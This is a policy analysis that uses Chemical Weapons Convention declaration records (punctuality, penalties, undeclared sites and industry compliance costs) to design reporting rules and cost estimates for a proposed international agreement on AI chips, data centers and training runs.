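Countries with more to declare are usually more punctual. Of the 37 states that forecast work at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 sites for 2026, 34 (92%) had declared their 2024 activities on time, compared with 35 of the other 53 declaring states (66%). Most states that were over a month late had no plants handling scheduled chemicals and declared mainly trade totals, so their lateness mostly delays the comparison of exports with imports.

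The forecasts arrived on time from 37 of 39 states for 2025 and 35 of 37 for 2026, or about 95% in both years. Belgium and Türkiye missed the deadline for 2026 by less than a week. Forecasts are on time more often, probably mainly because only countries with larger chemical industries have to file them. For Schedule 1 facilities, 21 of 24 states sent their 2026 forecasts on time, according to OPCW (2025).

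This is fairly encouraging for AI, because most of the chips are in a few countries with capable governments. But Ireland and Singapore, which are wealthy and host many data centers, are missing from the OPCW's lists of countries that declared on time for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Delays would also do more harm in an AI regime. If a chemical plant's report arrives a month late, the plant is usually still there. In a month, 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the developer can then use the chips for something else.

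### What silence means

For 2024, 90 states declared activities and 11 sent voluntary nil declarations. The other 92 members sent nothing. Most of them probably had nothing to declare, but the treaty does not require members to report that.

Andorra sent a nil declaration for 2020 and nothing for 2024. Laos declared activities for 2020 and is also missing from the list for 2024. Andorra probably still has no relevant industry and stopped sending an optional form. Laos might have stopped making or trading the chemicals, or it might have failed to file.

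OPCW staff deal with this by contacting states that declared activities one year but not the next. They asked eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but not filed for 2023 whether they still had something to declare. If all eight did and none ever filed, the true on-time rate for 2023 was about 71%. Eight states had likewise not filed for 2024 when the OPCW reported in June 2025. Seven more states declared activities by the following March, so some of the missing declarations may only have been very late.

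Comparing a country's declarations from one year to the next does not help if the country has never declared its industry or if a new factory has opened. By the end of May 2025, every member except Tonga had filed at least an initial declaration.

### Why governments struggle to file

A National Authority needs a law that makes companies report. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had told the OPCW that they had laws to carry out the treaty, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Only 130 had laws covering all the basic requirements, such as reporting trade in listed chemicals and punishing violations. Another 27 members had reported no law. Of these, 25 had a draft, but some countries' drafts have been stalled for years.

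The United States had the same problem at first. It joined the treaty in 1997 and had to submit its first declaration within 30 days, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until 1998.

Even where a law exists, the office that collects declarations may be too small. Governments told the OPCW about staff shortages, high turnover, poor record-keeping and a lack of technical expertise. Other ministries also fail to tell some National Authorities when relevant rules change. In such an office, one resignation could delay a declaration by months, because the replacement has to find out which companies to ask.

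Companies may not know they have to report, especially if they make ordinary products. The OPCW offers National Authorities help with "identifying declarable activities", so some governments evidently have trouble finding these companies too. A data-center landlord or a university with a large cluster could easily be unaware that it had to report under an AI agreement.

Changes to the rules also take a long time to reach national law. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change entered into force in June 2020. Five years later, 82 countries had it in their national law and 12 were still working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. In some countries the change took effect automatically, presumably because their laws refer to the treaty's list instead of copying it. The thresholds in an AI agreement would probably change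 more often, so national laws should refer to them in the same way. Some legislatures would object, since an international body could then change the duties of their companies without the legislature's vote.

### The 2007 decision

In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, asked all OPCW members to file their declarations on time. It told staff to publicize the requirements at regional meetings and asked states that expected difficulties to give early notice. The director-general has since reported regularly on which states file late.

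OPCW staff send every member a reminder each year, usually in January or February. In 2024 they also raised the subject at four regional meetings and two training courses, among other events. The OPCW publishes lists of the states that filed on time, such as OPCW (2025) for the November 2025 forecasts. It also pairs experienced National Authorities with others that need help. Ten states discussed new partnerships in the year to July 2025.

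The decision had no visible effect on punctuality for six years.

| Activities in | Average number of late states per year |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 36 |
| 2007–2012 | 40 |
| 2013–2018 | 16 |
| 2019–2023 | 20 |

The number dropped from 39 for 2012 to 22 for 2013. Years of training may have contributed, but the drop came too late to credit much of it to the 2007 decision. New national laws probably also helped, but states adopted them gradually, so they do not explain such a sudden fall.

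States rarely give the early notice that the Council requested. Only Denmark gave it for 2024, when 21 states were late, and Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave it for 2025. A state gains little by giving notice, because it faces no penalty for staying silent.

### Penalties for states and companies

A state that files its declaration late under the Chemical Weapons Convention suffers mainly embarrassment. According to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the Council "noted" the latest report on the punctuality of declarations in March 2026 and recorded no further action. Member states can vote to suspend a state's rights, as they did with Syria in 2021, but that suspension followed the use of chemical weapons and years of false declarations.

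Any member can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state. Five European countries made such a request about Russia in March 2026, and the Council's chairperson forwarded it the same day. A request like this is a serious diplomatic step, so governments are unlikely to make one over a declaration that is two weeks late.

Companies face stronger penalties, at least in law, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to punish violations under its own law. In Britain, for instance, missing the declaration deadline can be a crime. By July 2025, 118 states had reported full rules, including penalties, for collecting declarations about organic chemical plants, up from 96 in 2013. Another 15 had partial rules.

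A company can be prosecuted for sending its form to the government late, but the government faces no penalty for sending the country's declaration late.

### Plants that nobody declared

That leaves 60 members that have not reported any rules for declaring organic chemical plants. Many may have no such plants, but if one does, the plant's owner may have no legal duty to report it. The OPCW also found that some states with declarable plants had not yet reported the extra rules they needed.

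The clearest evidence of undeclared sites comes from Syria. According to the human rights group SNHR, Syria's June 2026 amendment to its declaration confirmed the OPCW staff's long-standing view that the declaration was incomplete.

Evidence that ordinary factories went undeclared is indirect. For example, India's list of facilities had grown sharply by 2009, and the increase may include existing plants that its National Authority had missed. The OPCW cannot publish site lists without each state's consent, so outside researchers cannot easily compare them with business directories. Researchers could make this comparison for the largest AI sites if members of an AI agreement agreed to publish those sites' addresses.

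### Training-data summaries in the EU

Technology companies may be a better guide than chemical companies to how AI developers would respond to mandatory declarations. The EU began requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training content in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for failing to do so until August 2026.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that no leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had published the required summary of its training data by March 2026. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data, which falls far short of the required form.

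The researchers reviewed five published summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four were good enough, including those from Hugging Face and Swiss AI. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model was not, so counting published summaries would have overstated compliance.

If small teams could write acceptable summaries, the large companies cannot blame the workload. Blankvoort and colleagues think the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement and protecting information from competitors. By August, AIAL could assess 39 summaries, and 20 were still missing. The threat of fines may explain some of the improvement, although developers also had five more months to prepare.

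Weak governments seem to account for much of the lateness under the CWC. AI developers, by contrast, have the staff to file declarations but also have secrets they want to keep. Training and reminders would do little to overcome that secrecy, so an AI agreement would need stronger enforcement than the CWC.

### Rules for an AI agreement

**Compulsory nil declarations.** If every member had to file, even with nothing to declare, failing to file would be a breach and falsely declaring nothing would be an explicit lie. For companies, the duty could be limited to operators of data centers large enough to need checking, for example those above 10 MW, since it would make no sense to ask every business in the country. These operators would have to file even if they had too few AI chips to declare.

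Quarterly filing would mostly burden countries with little to report. If the 92 members that filed nothing under the CWC for 2024 had to file quarterly, they would send 368 extra forms a year. An annual nil declaration would be enough for a country with no large data centers, provided it gave notice when one was about to open. Officials could declare "nil" without checking, so the form should ask which records they checked, such as those of chip imports and large electricity customers.

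**Automatic consequences.** A state that missed the deadline could automatically be named on a public list, then lose access to other members' data after 30 days and to new chip shipments after 90. Applied to the CWC's declarations for 2024, the 30-day rule would have affected 11 states and the 90-day rule six. Because the penalties would be automatic, a late state's allies could not block them. Members could still vote to lift a penalty, for instance after an earthquake or a war.

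The shipment ban would be hard on poor countries with small offices, which need help more than punishment. It would also do little to a country that made its own chips. Powerful states may refuse to join an agreement that could penalize them without a vote. Limiting the ban to countries with declarable AI sites would spare most of the countries with small offices but would not solve the other two problems.

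A milder consequence would be to keep a late state's previous entries in force, as the OPCW does with organic chemical plants. Inspectors could then visit those sites even if the state never submitted a new form. But the old figures would soon be wrong at a growing site, so the state should not be able to rely on them as its current declaration.

Fines could grow with the number of undeclared chips. At $31,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.55 billion, so their owner would hardly notice a fixed fine of $100,000. A fine of $10 per undeclared chip per day would come to $500,000 a day. But a company that discovered an old mistake might hide it to avoid a very large fine.

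A correction period would let a company that found 375 forgotten servers add them within 30 days of filing without penalty. The first declaration should have a longer period, perhaps 90 days, because many owners will not have counted their chips before.

A dishonest owner could leave chips out and add them only if an inspection seemed likely. The protection should therefore end for any site once inspectors have asked about it, and the National Authority should keep both the original and corrected forms. An owner that raised its figures every quarter just before a visit would be a good candidate for more inspections. The 30-day period also should not cover training runs that the developer failed to declare in advance, since a run could finish within that time.

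## What declarations cost firms

American companies spend about 3,700 hours a year on paperwork for the Chemical Weapons Convention, less than the work of two full-time employees, according to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*. Hosting inspectors takes them another 12,100 hours. These rough estimates suggest that paperwork would be a small expense for the owners of large data centers, who could lose far more money from delays, leaks and mistakes.

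### The chemical industry's hours

The department's 2025 estimate breaks down as follows, apart from four brief trade notices.

| Task | Hours each | Number per year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 filing | 10.6 | 2 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 filing | 11.9 | 64 | 762 |
| Schedule 3 filing | 2.5 | 86 | 215 |
| Other organic chemicals, full form | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 |
| Other organic chemicals, short forms | 5.1 | 135 | 689 |
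| Answering officials' questions | 1.7 | 50 | 85 |
| Inspection | 577 | 21 | 12,117 |

The hours per form come from a trial with nine companies before the American rules took effect. Only two companies tried the Schedule 3 form and four tried the one for other organic chemicals, which may explain why the more detailed Schedule 3 form seems to take half as long. For Schedules 1 and 2, officials multiplied the time per page by the number of pages. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) used the same hours in its *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), so the 2025 estimate leaves out any time that companies have since saved by filing online.

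The inspection figure of 577 hours is even weaker, because it is the average of two mock inspections from the 1990s. Companies must report what each real inspection cost them, and the average was $11,928. At the department's assumed labor cost of $56.52 an hour, that would pay for 211 hours. Even at 211 hours each, 21 inspections would take about 4,400 hours, more than all the year's filings.

The next table compares the 1999 forecast with later figures. Those for 2015 come from the department's *Paperwork Reduction Act Analysis* (2016).

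| | 1999 forecast | 2015 | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings per year | About 2,200 | 742 | 654 |
| Hours of paperwork | 11,656 | 4,036 | 3,698 |
| Inspections per year | 40 | 14 | 21 |
| Average cost of an inspection to the company | $54,172 | $7,218 | $11,928 |

Officials overestimated every item, and they overestimated the cost of an inspection by more than four times. Changes in the industry may explain part of the gap in filings. In Britain, the number of organizations declaring other organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

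It is harder to tell how many American companies do this work. The Federal Register (2025) gives 725 "respondents", but that is the total of filings, inspections and answers to questions, and one company can account for several.

The British National Authority contacts about 350 organizations a year. In 2025, one declared Schedule 1 activities, nine declared Schedule 2 and none declared Schedule 3. Another 253 reported quantities below the declaration thresholds, because Britain sets no minimum for its national totals of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The United States includes only companies above the thresholds in its totals.

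American rules also count each plant separately, whereas Britain adds up the plants on a site. The low American hours are therefore partly due to narrow rules. Copying those rules for AI would save companies work but leave some large campuses undeclared.

### What companies feared and what happened

In April 1997, nine days before the Senate approved the treaty, Senator Jesse Helms told a hearing that it would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. He expected small companies to suffer most, and quoted former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's argument that big companies' skill in dealing with governments keeps smaller competitors out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the treaty, but Helms objected that the association represented only 191 companies. Senator Joe Biden replied that about 2,000 companies would have duties, and that 90% of them would only have to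 fill in one brief form (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Biden's figure of 2,000 was closer to the actual number, though probably still too high.

Companies also worried about their trade secrets and about headlines linking them to chemical weapons. In 2000 congressional auditors questioned the first seven American companies that international inspectors had visited. None reported bad publicity, and they had generally been able to protect their secrets (Brock 2000, *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*). One had moved barrels of unrelated chemicals to a storage room, and another had covered the labels on its pipes.

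The seven companies reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000, which the auditors could not verify. One company included the cost of preparing its first declaration, another included a practice inspection, and a third included the business it lost by stopping production. The Commerce Department had not given them detailed guidance on what to include. An AI agreement should define the cost categories from the start, so that governments can see which parts of a declaration take the most work.

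### The work behind one filing

A company first has to decide whether it must file. In the chemical industry this takes a chemist or chemical engineer, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) assumed that most sites already employed one. A company unsure about a chemical can ask officials to classify it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025).

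The table sets out the main steps, with a suggested equivalent for computing.

| Step | Chemical company | Computing firm | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the duty applies | Identify listed chemicals | Identify AI chips, linked sites and affiliated firms | Once, then check quantities for each filing |
| Set up reporting | Get access to the online system | Connect inventory and billing records | Once |
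| Report the past | Declare activities from before the rules | Count existing chips and list existing models | Once |
| Gather data | Collect production and trade figures | Collect chip counts, training logs and customers' hours | Every filing |
| Review and certify | Have an accountable manager sign | Same | Every filing |
| Amend | Correct errors and add new plans | Same | When needed |
| Keep records | Store them for five years | Store them for five years, or longer for training runs | Continuously |

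Gathering the data seems to take most of the time. An American producer of other organic chemicals can submit one page instead of three if nothing has changed since last year. The Commerce Department estimates that this saves only 12 minutes out of 5.3 hours, because the company must collect the same figures to know that nothing has changed. A short form for AI firms would save little time unless it also reduced the information they had to find.

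Reporting past activities can be the hardest one-time step. The U.S. Bureau of Export Administration's draft *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) would have required some companies to report activities back to 1994. Several companies objected, and the bureau agreed not to penalize companies that no longer had the records for ordinary reasons, such as routine disposal. Developers listing AI models from 2022 onward would need a similar allowance.

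### An estimate for three computing firms

BIS estimated that its 2024 AI reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, according to the technology trade association CCIA (2024). That is about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 for each quarterly report. The estimate below combines this figure with the figures for chemical declarations.

| Task | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
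| Report on one site, each quarter | 12 | Commerce's figure for a Schedule 2 filing |
| All filings for one large training run | 80 | About one quarterly report under the 2024 proposal |
| Entry for one large customer | 1 | Assumes that billing software fills in most of it |
| Ownership check on a new large customer | 20 | Assumption |
| Following the rules and certifying, each year | 100 per firm | Assumption |

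Three hypothetical firms serve as examples. A hyperscale provider, one of the giant cloud companies, has 2 million H100s at 40 sites, ten large training runs a year, and 100 large customers, 25 of them new. A mid-sized cloud firm has 40,000 H100s at three sites, one large training run a year, and ten large customers, four of them new. A colocation landlord owns no chips but has three sites that together draw 60 MW, and 12 large tenants, three of them new. The landlord lists its tenants quarterly, while the cloud companies file customer entries monthly.

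| Hours per year | Hyperscale provider | Mid-sized cloud firm | Colocation landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,920 | 144 | 144 |
| Training runs | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Customers | 1,700 | 200 | 108 |
| Rules and certification | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 4,520 | 524 | 352 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $678,000 | $78,600 | $52,800 |

The hourly rate is more than two and a half times the one Commerce uses, to allow for expensive engineers and lawyers. The power figures should take less work where operators already collect them, as in the EU, which requires data centers to report on their energy use. Counting chips would be new work almost everywhere.

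At $31,000 per H100, spread over five years, the hyperscale provider spends $12.4 billion a year on chips, and declarations would add about 0.005% to that. The mid-sized firm spends $248 million a year, and declarations would add about 0.03%. The landlord buys no chips, but its declarations would cost about 0.13% of its $42 million electricity bill, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if all the estimated hours were ten times too low, perhaps because the first year required a full count of old hardware, declarations would add less than 0.5% to the cloud companies' chip spending.

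These totals exclude inspections, which would cost much more if firms had to stop work during them. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for a day wastes about $170,000 of their purchase price, more than twice what the mid-sized firm would spend on a year's paperwork.

### Delays, errors and leaks

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists four main concerns that American companies have about the treaty: the cost of compliance, trade secrets, legal liability and effects on trade.

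The largest cost to AI developers could be having to wait after declaring a training run before starting it. If 100,000 H100s stood idle for two weeks, the developer would waste about $24 million in chip time. It could avoid most of that by filing early or using the chips for other work, but plans often change late. The rules should therefore require developers to give notice before a run, but not to wait for permission.

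A mistake could also cost a firm more than the paperwork does. Under the fine suggested earlier, $10 per undeclared chip per day, a firm that overlooked 3,000 chips for 90 days would owe $2.7 million. That is about 34 times the mid-sized firm's yearly filing cost, so its managers would probably spend extra hours on recounts and legal advice before signing. A correction period would reduce this risk. It would also help to give firms binding written answers to questions such as whether two linked buildings count as one site. In the chemical regime, the bureau considered itself bound only by advice it gave in writing.

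The cost of exposing a firm's plans is hard to estimate. A rival that learned when a developer would start a large training run could change its own release date or try to hire the developer's team. The seven chemical companies' experience is reassuring, but each had hosted only one round of inspections, and their secrets were mostly about processes they already used. An AI firm's forecast of new chips would reveal its plans, so this entry in the declaration needs the most protection.

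### Smaller firms

Rumsfeld's argument also applies to computing. The mid-sized firm in the estimate would pay $1.97 per chip, against $0.34 for the hyperscale provider, largely because the provider spreads its fixed costs over fifty times as many chips. Neither amount is large enough to determine which firm survives. But a startup with only 100 chips would pay about $22,000 a year to file full site reports every quarter, or 3.6% of what it spends on chips. A reporting threshold of 10,000 chips would exempt it.

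Some small firms would still have duties, including resellers, chip distributors and companies with a few dozen chips in a large building. A shorter form would not help them much, as the chemical short form shows. They should report only facts they can copy from an invoice, such as the model, quantity and serial numbers of their chips. Governments should find out early how many such firms there are. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration expected its chemical rules to affect about 2,000 companies but could not say how many were small.

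Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects. The cost seems manageable for a project with a budget, since a run of 10^25 FLOP uses roughly $5 million of chip time and the filings would add $12,000. The 2024 proposal had a threshold ten times higher, which few open-source projects could reach. A volunteer group might have more trouble finding someone willing to certify the form and accept legal responsibility for it.

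Business groups mostly objected to how often companies would have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. CCIA would have accepted reports every six months and asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Yearly site reports would save the hyperscale provider 1,440 hours, or $216,000, which is the cost of leaving 100,000 H100s idle for about three hours. That saving seems too small to justify leaving inspectors with year-old figures. Firms with only one or two sites could reasonably file every six months, provided they still gave notice of large additions.

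### One filing for several authorities

If the mid-sized firm's three sites were in three countries, it would have to follow three sets of rules. Its fixed work would rise from 100 hours to 300 and its total from 524 to 724. If each government also required the firm to report the training run in a different format, the total could reach 884 hours, almost 70% more than under a single system.

The chemical industry shows how duplicate reporting arises. American officials hoped to avoid new forms by using data that companies already reported under environmental laws, but those laws covered different chemicals, applied only to manufacturers, and set deadlines too late for the treaty. Computing firms face a similar mixture of energy reports, export-control reports and notifications about AI models. Before governments could share a form, they would have to agree on site codes, rules for measuring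 chip speed, and the definition of a customer's parent company.

Firms could then report each fact once. They would send site reports to the country where the chips are, and training-run declarations to the developer's home country. The home country would send the other countries involved the parts they needed. Software could do much of the copying. The Bureau of Export Administration designed its chemical database to copy one answer into every OPCW field that required it.

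Governments may still insist on separate filings so that each can prosecute false statements under its own law. A firm could instead sign a single certificate that names the law of every country receiving the data. The firm would then face prosecution in several countries for one false entry, so the countries should agree in advance which of them would prosecute.
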